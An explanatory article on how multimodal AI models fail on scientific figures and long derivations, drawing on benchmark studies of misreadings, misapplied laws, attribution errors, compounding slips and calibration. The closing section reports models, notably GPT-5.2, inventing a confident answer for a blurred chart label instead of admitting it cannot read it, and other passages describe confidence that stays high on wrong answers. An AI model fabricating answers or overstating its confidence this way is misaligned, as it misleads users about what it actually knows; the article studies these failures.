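*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), a paper on models that grade other models, includes a machine-written answer with a version of this mistake. The question asks how the disease in a pedigree is inherited, and the answer correctly says that it is recessive. But it calls one daughter a carrier because such children have a 25% chance of being affected, a 50% chance of being carriers and a 25% chance of being neither. Those probabilities don't establish that she is a carrier. She must be one because her own child is affected and so inherited one faulty copy from her. The paper presents this as the better of two answers. One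 example doesn't show how common the mistake is, but it shows that a correct conclusion can hide it.

Ordinary software can do this calculation by rule, and *A ProbLog program to infer individual genotypes from familial phenotypes* (2026) describes one such tool. The paper also cites the view that pedigree analysis is among the most important tasks to automate with machine learning, and among the riskiest for patients if nobody can inspect how the model works.

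### How often the law is at fault

*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,586 problems with diagrams from the training material of Chinese physics olympiad contestants. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28.1% of them, and the best model, Grok 4.2, solved 33.7%. The researchers sorted 100 of Claude's wrong answers by cause. Choosing the wrong law or using a law outside its conditions caused 25, misreading the set-up or the geometry caused 39, and most of the rest came from algebra mistakes or unfinished solutions.

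In one of the law errors, the model said that a country between 20° and 50° north could keep an unpowered satellite above its own territory. This is impossible because the plane of any unpowered orbit passes through the Earth's centre, so the satellite has to cross the equator.

Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-Rho*, found a similar share with a different model and easier questions, mostly from school mathematics, physics and chemistry. They inspected 52 problems that GPT-5.4 got wrong. Misread figures accounted for 63.5% and calculation errors for 7.7%. The other 28.8% were what they call knowledge errors, such as using a theorem that doesn't apply or assuming something the problem doesn't state.

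These shares are uncertain because misreading an image is hard to distinguish from misapplying a law. One PhysElite question asks for a proof that the maximum energy density of black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal hot object, grows as the fifth power of the temperature T. Claude answered that it grows as T⁴, citing the Stefan–Boltzmann law. That law gives the total energy, which is the area under the radiation curve. On a plot against wavelength, the peak rises as T⁵ while the curve narrows as 1/T, so the area grows as T⁴. On a plot against frequency, the peak would rise only as T³, so which law applies depends on the axis label. Xu and colleagues classified this error as misperception, although the model applied a law about the curve's area to its height.

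Geometry has the same problem. When a line crosses two parallel lines, corresponding angles are equal, while consecutive interior angles add up to 180°. If one angle is 70° and the model mistakes its consecutive interior angle for a corresponding angle, it answers 70° instead of 110°. It may have misjudged where the angles lie or confused the names. *GeoThought* (2025) attributes 87.5% of its best model's errors to misjudged spatial relations and gives this confusion as an example.

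Removing the figure separates reading errors from reasoning errors more cleanly. Xiang and colleagues found that on versions of the SeePhys Pro problems written entirely in words, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 made mainly physical modelling and reasoning errors. As more of the problem moved into the figure, the models also made reading errors.

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, also gave the relations in the diagram as text to a small model, a specially trained Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 195 problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 tries, GPT-5.4 checked one solution with the right answer. It judged that the given facts supported the reasoning in only 12 of these solutions. People who reviewed 20 of GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with all of them. A larger model would probably do much better, but the result shows that a model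 can often reach the right answer through steps that the given facts don't support.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested chatbots, including GPT-5.2, on simpler physics, with questions about relative motion. It found that they failed mainly because they misread the diagrams, and that their reasoning errors were concentrated in a few questions. This suggests that misapplied laws matter more as problems get harder.

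### Choosing between true explanations

Many research questions are about why something happened. For example, several features of a molecule may contribute to an effect, and a chemist who wants to improve the molecule needs to know which one matters most. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify that feature.

Language models searched about 5,000 chemistry papers for drawings whose accompanying text explains an observed effect. This left 1,180 multiple-choice questions from 383 papers. Each question shows a molecule or a reaction and states an effect. Each of the four options names a different feature of the drawing and gives a plausible way it could cause the effect. The correct option is the explanation given in the source paper.

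GPT-5.4 scored 78.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.0%. These scores are too close to rank the three models. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 58.8%. Eight chemists answered 600 of the questions without seeing the papers and averaged 73.3%, with individual scores from 68.3% to 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on the same questions.

The models needed the drawings. When Chen and colleagues removed only the image, GPT-5 fell from 77.0% to 23.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.0% to 20.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 78.5% to 24.5%. In the main test, each model answered every question three times and got no credit if all three answers differed. Under this rule, a model that guessed afresh each time would score 15.6% on average, and one that always repeated its first guess would score 25%. If the control used the same rule, guessing could produce all three scores, so scores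 below 25% don't mean that the wording misled the models.

One question shows a catalyst holding two molecules together at the moment they react, and asks which feature most directly stabilises this arrangement. GPT-5.4 identified the catalyst's phosphate group, two ordinary hydrogen bonds and a weaker contact between a carbon-bound hydrogen and an oxygen. It chose the phosphate group, reasoning that this organises everything else. The correct answer was the weak contact, because it forms only in the favoured arrangement, while the phosphate group also holds the competing ones together.

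Suppose the phosphate group lowers the energy of both arrangements by 40 kJ/mol and the weak contact lowers only one by 4 kJ/mol. At room temperature, the favoured product then forms about five times as fast as the other, entirely because of the weak contact. GPT-5.4 picked the stronger effect, which is the same for both arrangements. Its answer isn't absurd, because the question asks what stabilises the arrangement without mentioning the competing ones, and a reader has to infer that the comparison matters.

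### Why attribution errors fall least

A chemistry professor sorted three models' wrong answers to the 600 questions into errors of perception, knowledge and attribution. The third model, ChemVLM, is small and was trained for chemistry, mainly on recognising structures and answering exam questions.

| | Perception | Knowledge | Attribution | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 140 |
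| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60 | 90 | 150 | 300 |
| ChemVLM | 100 | 150 | 160 | 410 |

GPT-5.4 makes 90% fewer perception errors than ChemVLM, 80% fewer knowledge errors and 38% fewer attribution errors. Attribution errors still make up a larger share of its errors (71%, compared with 39% for ChemVLM) because the other kinds fell more. *ThinkWise* (2026) shows the same effect in two versions of a small model, where training reduced the share of perception errors by 8.4 percentage points and the share of calculation errors rose by 8.5.

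The counts also need correcting, because a model can make an attribution error only on a question where it has already got the features and the chemistry right. ChemVLM did so on at most 350 questions and then chose the wrong feature on 160 of them (46%). GPT-5.4 did so on up to 560 and chose wrongly on 100 (18%). By this measure, the rate of attribution errors falls by 61%. The other two kinds of error still fall by more, but the gap is much smaller than the raw counts suggest. The true improvement may be larger, because ChemVLM's 190 right answers probably include many lucky guesses.

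One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the scientific literature rarely states which feature matters most. Chen and colleagues found text about 9,670 of the structures they extracted, but only 1,264 of those had a sentence explaining an effect by a visible feature. Textbooks describe what a chemical group usually does, and a model can learn this from thousands of examples, but its training data contains far fewer examples of someone comparing the importance of that group with others in the same molecule.

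The written reasoning fits this account. A chemist who read GPT-5.4's 100 attribution errors found that the model often chose an explanation common in chemistry over a less typical one that the drawing supported. This resembles the error of the models that counted two kidneys where the scan showed one, except that here the model had detected the unusual feature and dismissed it.

### What extra information repaired

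Chen and colleagues tested their sorting of errors by giving GPT-5.4 the information that each kind of error suggested it lacked. They gave it the 140 questions it had answered wrongly again in four ways: unchanged, with a description of the features named in the options, with a statement of the chemistry linking each feature to the effect, and with both. Experts checked these additions, which did not indicate which feature mattered most. The table shows how many questions GPT-5.4 then got right.

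| Original error | Unchanged | Features described | Chemistry supplied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (10) | 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Knowledge (30) | 5 | 7 | 21 | 23 |
| Attribution (100) | 14 | 17 | 16 | 19 |

Adding descriptions to the question repaired most perception errors, and adding chemistry repaired most knowledge errors. Repairs of attribution errors rose only from 14 to 19, which is within the range of chance. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern. Adding both repaired 24 of its 150 attribution errors, compared with 18 when the question was unchanged.

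The first column also shows that these errors tend to recur. When GPT-5.4 was asked again, with a majority vote over three tries, it was still wrong on 119 of the 140 questions. The model wasn't simply unstable, because it again gave correct answers to 96 of 100 questions it had gotten right before. A user who repeats a question about causes after a wrong answer will usually get the same wrong cause.

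The experiment doesn't prove that the model had all the knowledge it needed. The added chemistry explained how each feature could produce the effect and when the principle applies, but not how large the effect is in that molecule. Some of what looks like poor judgement may come from not knowing details, such as that the phosphate group is present in the competing arrangements or that the weak contact contributes a few kilojoules.

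### How far to trust the sorting

The professor sorted errors by reading the models' written reasoning, which may not show the real cause of an answer. Three other chemists sorted all 850 wrong answers again and agreed in 96.5% of cases, but they were reading the same text. The repair experiment is better evidence, because each kind of information mainly fixed the errors it was supposed to fix. All nine counts in the table of errors are multiples of ten, which would be very unlikely by chance in answers sorted by hand, so the exact proportions need independent replication.

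The answer key may also be flawed, because each answer rests on one paper's explanation, which may be wrong or may overlook a rival cause. The experts' answers reduce this concern. At least five of the eight chose the paper's explanation on 94.0% of the questions, without having seen the paper. When two or three of them missed it, they picked different wrong options 77.5% of the time, about what random choice would give. If the key had regularly missed an equally good explanation, they would have picked the same wrong option more often. Of GPT-5.4's 140 errors, 125 were on questions that most of the experts got right.

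Individual experts were much less reliable outside their own fields. Chen and colleagues closely examined one expert, a professor of organic and medicinal chemistry who had marked each question as inside or outside his area.

| | Professor | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside his field (340 questions) | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his field (260 questions) | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All 600 questions | 71.7% | 76.7% |

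He also solved 60 of the 100 questions on which GPT-5.4 had made an attribution error. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 matches the experts' overall scores because of its breadth, but is still much worse than a specialist at weighing causes. The comparison probably favours the professor. He labelled the questions while answering them, so he may have marked some as outside his field because he found them hard, which would raise his score on the rest. The comparison also covers only one specialist.

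A different prompt may help a little. Chen and colleagues told three open models to check the drawing for evidence for each option before choosing, and to discount explanations that were plausible in general but poorly supported by the structure shown. Accuracy rose by 3.1 to 5.3 points. They didn't report trying the prompt on GPT-5.4, the model whose errors had led them to the idea.

A better test of an attribution is to change one feature and leave the others alone. One question asks why a molecule passes unusually fast from one excited state to another after absorbing energy. The professor chose its carbonyl group, the usual explanation for molecules of this type. GPT-5.4 chose a sulphur atom, as the paper did. The evidence for sulphur comes from comparing thioxanthone, the central part of the molecule, with xanthone, which has an oxygen atom in place of the sulphur. Both have the carbonyl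 group, but xanthone makes the change much more slowly.

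## Errors in long derivations

A model can read the figure correctly, choose the right law and still go wrong in the working. Suppose a sketch shows a ball thrown straight up at 12 m/s from a balcony 9 m above the ground. With gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the ball's height in metres after t seconds is

h = 9 + 12t − 5t²

The ball lands when h = 0, which gives t = 3 or t = −0.6. The negative time is before the throw, so the ball lands after 3 s.

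Suppose a question with a sketch asks when a ball thrown upwards at 12 m/s from a balcony 9 m high will hit the ground. Taking g as 10 m/s², the ball's height in metres after t seconds is 9 + 12t − 5t², so it lands after 3.0 s. If the model drops the 9, it gets 2.4 s, which is when the ball passes the balcony on its way down. If it flips the sign of 12t, it gets 0.6 s, the right answer for a ball thrown downwards. If the sketch gives the height as 900 cm and the model doesn't convert it, it gets 14.7 s. A model can also miss a case. Asked when the ball is 16 m above the ground, it may answer 1.0 s and leave out 1.4 s, when the ball passes the same height again.

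Some errors are easier to catch because they contradict other steps. For example, the ball loses 10 m/s every second and reaches its highest point after 1.2 s, so it can't land after 0.6 s. The answer 2.4 s is harder to catch because a user has to put it back into the formula to see that the ball is still 9 m up.

GPT-4o made a mistake of this kind on a question in *SciVQR*. A ball hangs from two ropes, with rope A at an angle θ from the vertical and rope B pulling horizontally. The question asks for the ratio of the tension in A just after B is cut to the tension before. GPT-4o correctly wrote that before the cut only the vertical part of the tension carries the weight, so T cos θ = mg. After the cut, the ball starts to swing at right angles to the rope, so the forces along the rope balance and the tension is mg cos θ. The correct ratio is therefore cos²θ. GPT-4o instead set the tension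 after the cut equal to the full weight, mg, and answered cos θ, which at 60° gives 1/2 instead of 1/4. Setting the tension to mg also conflicts with the model's first equation, because rope A still hangs at the same angle.

Models sometimes miss cases in harder problems. In an olympiad problem from *PhysElite*, Claude Opus 4.6 took zero tension in a rope to mean that the whole system was in free fall, and found only one of the two solutions. Xu and colleagues sorted 100 of this model's wrong answers and attributed 18 to algebra errors, 13 to unfinished derivations and 6 to arithmetic errors.

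A few numerical errors can lead to a wrong answer in a long and otherwise sound solution. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) describes a model that worked through a chart question in the right order but calculated an average as 9.5% instead of 6.3% and read one value as 13.5% instead of 5.6%. Its final answer was wrong, although three-quarters of its steps were correct.

### How small error rates add up

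If a model gets each step of a derivation right with probability p, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to s:

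n = ln s / ln p

A model has an even chance of correctly completing a derivation of about 34 steps if each step is 98% reliable, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of derivation it can complete with the same chance of success. A gain from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a benchmark of one-step questions, but it raises the chance of getting a 50-step derivation right from 61% to 95%.

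The formula assumes that reliability stays the same throughout and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show that the first does not hold for real models.

### Why models depart from the formula

In one experiment, models received a list of words, each paired with a whole number, and were then given one word at a time. They had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first word, but its chance of getting every total right fell below 50% within 15 words. That corresponds to an average reliability of about 95% per step, so its reliability must have dropped along the way.

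One cause of errors was the model's earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of previous turns, the model made more new errors, as did larger models. Versions of Qwen3 trained as reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, kept their accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. Their working didn't refer back to the old answers, so they seem to have avoided the effect by ignoring old mistakes rather than correcting them.

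With reasoning on, GPT-5 could add 2,176 such numbers in a single reply and be right at least 80% of the time. By the formula, that is about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. The steps in this task are all easy and alike, and none involves an image, so a 20-step physics solution may be far less reliable than these figures suggest.

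Models that do revisit their steps depart from the formula in a simple way. Suppose a model makes a slip in a share e of its steps and later catches a share c of its slips. The chance of a correct derivation becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A model that makes an error in 2% of steps and catches half of its errors has an 82% chance of finishing a 20-step derivation with no uncorrected errors, the same as a model that makes an error in 1% of steps and catches none. If the first model catches nine in ten of its errors, its chance rises to 96%. These figures leave out cases where the model "corrects" a step that was right.

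How often models catch their errors depends on where the errors occur. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared the first part of a small reasoning model's working with its final answer. When the first part led to a wrong result, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. Question difficulty could explain some of this drop, since hard questions cause both early and final errors. But the drop was still 33% among the easier questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it.

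Steps also differ in risk. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors cluster at a few decision points, while most of what a model writes becomes more predictable as it goes on. For example, a 20-step derivation with three hard steps, each 90% reliable, and 17 routine steps, each 99.9% reliable, has a 72% chance of success. Adding 20 more routine steps lowers it only to 70%, whereas the simple formula, using the average reliability of the original 20 steps, would give 53%.

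Most models in Xu and colleagues' olympiad study did worse on medium problems than on hard ones, even though the difficulty ratings partly reflect the length of the solution. Human contestants did steadily worse as difficulty rose. The researchers suspect that training on competition problems had prepared the models for the hard set.

Arbuzov and colleagues also report that errors at these decision points differ between attempts, so a majority vote recovers much of the lost accuracy. If attempts were independent, taking the majority answer of three would raise an 82% chance of success to 91%. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, however, majority voting helped only slightly. Voting can't help if every attempt starts from the same misread label.

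A model that reasons longer can also fail questions that a quicker model gets right. *KMMMU* examined 25 mathematics questions that Qwen3-VL-32B solved but its reasoning version failed. In 18 of them, the reasoning version began a plausible or partly correct solution but stopped before reaching a final answer. On engineering and science questions, it more often misidentified a device or curve as a familiar type early on, then built a coherent solution on that mistake.

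### Wrong premises and faulty inferences

SciVQR, published in May 2026, has 3,254 questions with images, covering six subjects from high school to graduate level. It evaluates models from 2024 and 2025, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Geography | Astronomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.4 | 50.3 | 60.1 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 66.5 |
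| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.3 | 51.8 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 65.5 | 67.5 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 66.0 |
| o1 | 79.2 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 80.6 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| o4-mini | 84.5 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.2 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 78.6 | 76.2 | 72.0 |

The last four are reasoning models, and they gained most in the subjects with long derivations. From GPT-4o to o4-mini, the score rose by 37 points in mathematics but by less than 5 in astronomy. The same contrast appears within a single small model, Keye-VL-1.5-8B, which can either reason or answer directly. Turning on its reasoning added 31.2 points in mathematics and 5.3 in geography.

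Multiple-choice questions make up 78% of the set and inflate some of these scores. GPT-4o got 81.4% of the multiple-choice astronomy questions right but only 31.7% of the free-response ones.

The researchers also sorted 100 wrong answers from each of four models by cause.

| Cause | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | MiMo-VL-7B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting premise | 43 | 37 | 15 | 15 |
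| Faulty inference | 14 | 14 | 49 | 29 |
| Misused evidence | 6 | 14 | 4 | 15 |
| Skipped step | 8 | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| Misread image | 28 | 23 | 23 | 16 |
| Refusal or missing knowledge | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Correct on the whole set* | *45.0%* | *60.7%* | *69.2%* | *79.3%* |

Errors by the two models without long reasoning mostly came from a wrong premise, while errors by the two reasoning models more often came from a faulty inference. SciVQR attributes this to longer chains of reasoning giving a model more chances to slip. The counts support that explanation for one of the reasoning models but not for o4-mini. GPT-4o got 39.3% of questions wrong, and 14% of those errors were faulty inferences, or about 5.5 per 100 questions. The same calculation gives 6.0 for o4-mini, which is no real difference in samples of this size. Inference errors made up twice as large a share of o4-mini's errors mainly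 because it had only about 3.1 wrong premises per 100 questions, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o.

MiMo-VL-7B made more faulty inferences than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of the same size, at about 15 per 100 questions compared with 8. This may be partly because MiMo-VL-7B reached the inference step on many questions where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had already failed. As with the attribution errors that Chen and colleagues counted in chemistry, a larger share of one kind of error doesn't by itself mean weaker reasoning.

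Skipped steps are harder to interpret. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its reasoning models' working, so o4-mini may have done some of the 24 missing steps without showing them.

More recent models still make many of their errors before the derivation begins. *Sci-MMR* (2026) sorted 1,014 wrong answers from eight multimodal models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7. It attributed 57.2% to problems with finding or reading the evidence and 31.8% to problems with reasoning. These shares differ from o4-mini's on SciVQR, but the questions and sorting rules were also different.

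### One problem in ten versions

A model may get a single problem right partly through luck or convenient numbers. Azmi and colleagues therefore wrote 606 school-level problem templates for Sci-Rho (June 2026), each a short program that draws the figure and calculates the solution. Each run changes something, such as the numbers, shapes, colours, arrangement of objects or type of function. The researchers tested 17 models on 42,420 problems, made up of ten variants of each template in seven languages.

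They score each model in two ways. Let c be 1 when the model solves variant j of template i and 0 when it doesn't. With N templates and M = 10 variants,

average accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

The minimum is 1 only if the model solves all ten variants. The table gives both scores for the English version, as percentages.

| Subject (templates) | GPT-5.4, average | GPT-5.4, worst case | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average | Gemini 2.5 Pro, worst case | Qwen3.5-27B, average | Qwen3.5-27B, worst case |
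|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (199) | 90.3 | 72.4 | 86.2 | 66.3 | 85.1 | 60.3 |
| Physics (195) | 94.6 | 84.6 | 90.4 | 69.2 | 87.0 | 56.4 |
| Chemistry (137) | 94.4 | 78.8 | 91.7 | 70.1 | 90.9 | 65.7 |
| Biology (23) | 72.2 | 47.8 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 65.7 | 39.1 |
| Computer science (52) | 95.4 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 75.0 | 89.2 | 63.5 |

Biology has only 23 templates, so GPT-5.4's score of 47.8% corresponds to 11 of them. Models with similar averages can also have very different worst-case scores. Qwen3.5-27B and the larger Qwen3.5-122B average 83.6% and 82.6% over the five subjects, but their worst-case scores are 57.0% and 45.1%.

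In English, GPT-5.4 solved all ten variants of 472 templates and got 463 variants of the other 134 templates wrong. If its errors had been spread at random across all the templates, it would have solved every variant of only about 45% of them, instead of 78%. The failures therefore cluster in particular problems. GPT-5.4 still solved 65% of the variants of those 134 templates, so a user who tried one of these problems once would probably see a correct answer and conclude that the model could do it.

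The language of the question made little difference to the strongest models. GPT-5.4 averaged 89.4% in English and between 88.0% and 90.2% in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Kazakh and Swahili. Smaller models lost more. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, fell from 60.0% in English to 43.5% in Swahili. These results don't cover figures or reasoning in other languages, since the figures stayed in English and every model was prompted to reason in English.

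### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

The gap between the two scores is not evidence that models memorise published problems. A drop in accuracy from the published version of a problem to new versions would suggest memorising, but this comparison is only among ten variants with newly drawn values. About 38% of the Sci-Rho problems are also original.

Chance explains some of the gap. Azmi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and random word choice on, and they didn't repeat any problem unchanged. A model that solves the same question 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

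Some variants are harder than others. A figure with 17 dots is harder to count than one with 4, although the method is the same. This complicates comparisons between kinds of change. GPT-5.4 got 37.0% of the problems with varying colours wrong and 5.5% of those with varying numbers, but these are different problems, and only 100 instances varied the colours. To show that colour caused the failures, the researchers would have to change only the colours in a problem.

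Strict scoring also adds to the gap. One template shows a parabola and a line that cuts it at A and B, and asks for the point T where the curve is parallel to the line. For any parabola, T's x-coordinate is halfway between those of A and B. In one variant, A is at x = −2.48 and B is at x = 1.68, and GPT-5.4 correctly answered −0.40. In another, the correct answer was 0.01. The model began the calculation correctly but then relied on the drawing, where T appears to lie near zero, and got it wrong. Sci-Rho accepts answers within 1% of the key, which here means within 0.0001. If the figure gives coordinates to two decimals, as in the first variant, the midpoint is uncertain by up to 0.005, so even a correct calculation could meet the tolerance only by rounding the same way as the key.

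A model that shows no drop in accuracy may still not be reading the figure. *MathSight* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL university mathematics problems with the original figure, a hand-drawn copy and a photograph. In more than 80% of cases the model was right on all three or wrong on all three, which the paper takes to mean that the models relied on the text. But a model that read all three figures well would be just as consistent. The Sci-Rho variants are more informative because a redrawn figure can change the correct answer, and a model that ignores the figure can't detect the change.

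The newest models are more consistent than earlier ones, but their reliability still varies. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures how low a model's reliability can fall, gives Gemini 4 Neon a best case of 100% and a worst case of 85.8%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures are 99.3% and 63.0%. More reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. Gemini 4 Carbon's worst case rose from 63.1% at the low reasoning setting to 80.5% at the high one, but Claude Opus 5.5's rose only from 61.1% to 63.0% between its lowest and highest settings. These scores cover the whole exam, so they are weak evidence about questions with figures.

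### Right answers with faulty steps

An error in a derivation doesn't always change the answer, because another error may cancel it or later steps may not use the faulty one. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) found that solutions with right answers usually had better steps than those with wrong answers, but that the difference was small for weak models, which sometimes reach the right answer by chance.

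Azmi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check its own steps on Sci-Rho against the reference solutions. It judged 91.1% of them valid in mathematics, 95.0% in physics and 81.8% in biology. If every invalid step ruined the answer, an eight-step solution, like one GPT-5.4 wrote for the parabola, would be right only 47% of the time in mathematics, but the model got 90.3% right. One reason for the gap is that the checker also marked a step invalid if it only repeated an earlier one, so fewer steps were wrong than these percentages suggest. Azmi and colleagues don't report how many right answers contained an invalid step.

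On harder problems, from olympiads, Xu and colleagues found that Grok 4.2 gave the right answer 33.7% of the time but got every step fully correct only 21.8% of the time. As a rough estimate, at least a third of its right answers therefore had some fault in the working. Many of these faults may be minor, because the three language models that did the grading could give half marks for a step.

A solution can also leave out most of the argument without saying anything false. *Beyond Final Answers* describes a geometry problem that Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly. The model's steps were all valid, but they covered only 6 of the 31 steps in the reference solution and skipped the proof that two triangles were congruent. This omission would matter to a student who needed the proof, but not to an engineer who needed only the length.

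The most careful count comes from text-only physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists and language models mark only the first false step in each solution. They found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 correct answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't judge how much each error mattered to the rest of the argument, so some may be harmless. None of these errors would have passed in a computer-checked proof, where a program tests every step.

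## Whether an error shows, and which checks catch it

A program that checks every step of a derivation can't check whether the starting numbers match the figure. If a model misreads a force graph as ending at 5 m instead of 4 m but reasons correctly from there, the derivation passes. For someone who relies on a model's answers, the errors that matter are the ones that remain after checking, and these can be a very different mix from all the errors the model makes.

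### The errors that remain after checking

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about figures. It misreads the figure in 50 of them and makes a derivation slip in another 150. The user's checks catch a fifth of the misreadings and nine tenths of the slips, and the user discards the answers that fail. That removes 10 misreadings and 135 slips, leaving 855 answers. Of these, 40 rest on a misreading and 15 contain a slip, so 6.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. Misreadings are a quarter of the model's errors but 73% of the errors the user accepts.

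If errors of kind k occur in a share eₖ of answers and the checks catch a share cₖ of them, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = Σ eₖ(1 − cₖ) / (1 − Σ eₖcₖ)

A new model that made no derivation slips would eliminate three-quarters of the errors, but 4.0% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. Keeping the old model and also catching nine-tenths of the misreadings would lower that to 2.4%.

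The calculation assumes that no answer contains both errors, that every error makes the answer wrong, and that the checks never reject a right answer. The last assumption is optimistic. If the checks also rejected a tenth of the 800 right answers, 7.1% of the accepted answers would be wrong and the user would lose 80 right ones. The calculation also assumes that the user discards any answer that fails a check. If the user instead keeps asking until an answer passes, a persistent misreading has several chances to get through.

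The catch rates are invented, but there is some evidence that models are better at checking derivations than images. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. In four attempts, OpenAI's o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs and none of the reused or manipulated images. But GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the images and fewer than 5% of the equation errors, so the weakness with images isn't universal. False alarms were a bigger problem, since only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported were on the list, or about 15 false alarms for each real error. These models date from early 2025, and spotting a reused image is a different task from reading a value off an axis.

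### Stated confidence

An obvious check is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply helps only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. A low value is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a model gets 90% of text questions and 50% of plot questions right, and states 90% for every text question and 50% for every plot. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence gives no clue about which half of the plots it got wrong.

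Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found something similar in small open models. They took Qwen3-VL-4B's solutions to mathematics problems with figures, replaced the passage describing the image with a different one, and asked for the model's confidence again. The confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases, and in 82–90% of cases for a version of the model with extra calibration training. When they hid the whole solution from the model, its confidence rose, though it should have fallen.

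Phrases expressing doubt had little effect on the models' confidence either. Yang and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me recheck" in the working and compared the model's confidence just before and just after each one. In 78.5% of cases, Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One solution with six such phrases ended in a wrong answer and a stated confidence of 9 out of 10. These phrases warn a reader of a possible error better than the stated confidence does.

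Some software reports the probability that a model assigns to its answer instead of the confidence the model states, but this has the same weakness. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the fifth of each model's answers that depended least on the image. For most models, 25–30% of these answers on HallusionBench, a test set that includes altered figures, were wrong but had above-median confidence. If a model were wrong half the time and its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the figure would be 25%.

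Misreadings also seem to be the errors models are most confident about. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which describes the calibration training that Yang and colleagues tested, reports that most of its models' confident wrong answers came from invented or misread image details. The paper counts any confidence above 40% as high, so some of these answers were only mildly confident.

### Unreadable labels and false captions

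A model could also warn the user by admitting that it can't read part of a figure. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested this with SciFigBench, a benchmark of 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from 187 papers. In 228 figures they blurred an element that couldn't be inferred from the rest of the figure, then asked eight models about it. In one chart the hidden label was "Academic Funding", but GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the chart.

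The table shows five of the models. Description quality is a score out of 100 for how well a model described the original figures. The last three rows give the share of misleading statements that each model resisted, with half marks for hedged answers in the last two rows.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-VL-235B | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description quality | 90.2 | 91.6 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
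| Admitted that the blurred element was unreadable | 71% | 8% | 19% | 15% | 5% |
| Resisted false claims in the caption | 89% | 89% | 74% | 54% | 5% |
| Resisted questions about things not in the figure | 88% | 77% | 63% | 67% | 4% |
| Resisted wrong values in the question | 91% | 75% | 76% | 64% | 4% |

The two best models describe figures about equally well but behave very differently when they can't see something. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of those cases, so a few of its replies must have admitted the problem and still guessed.

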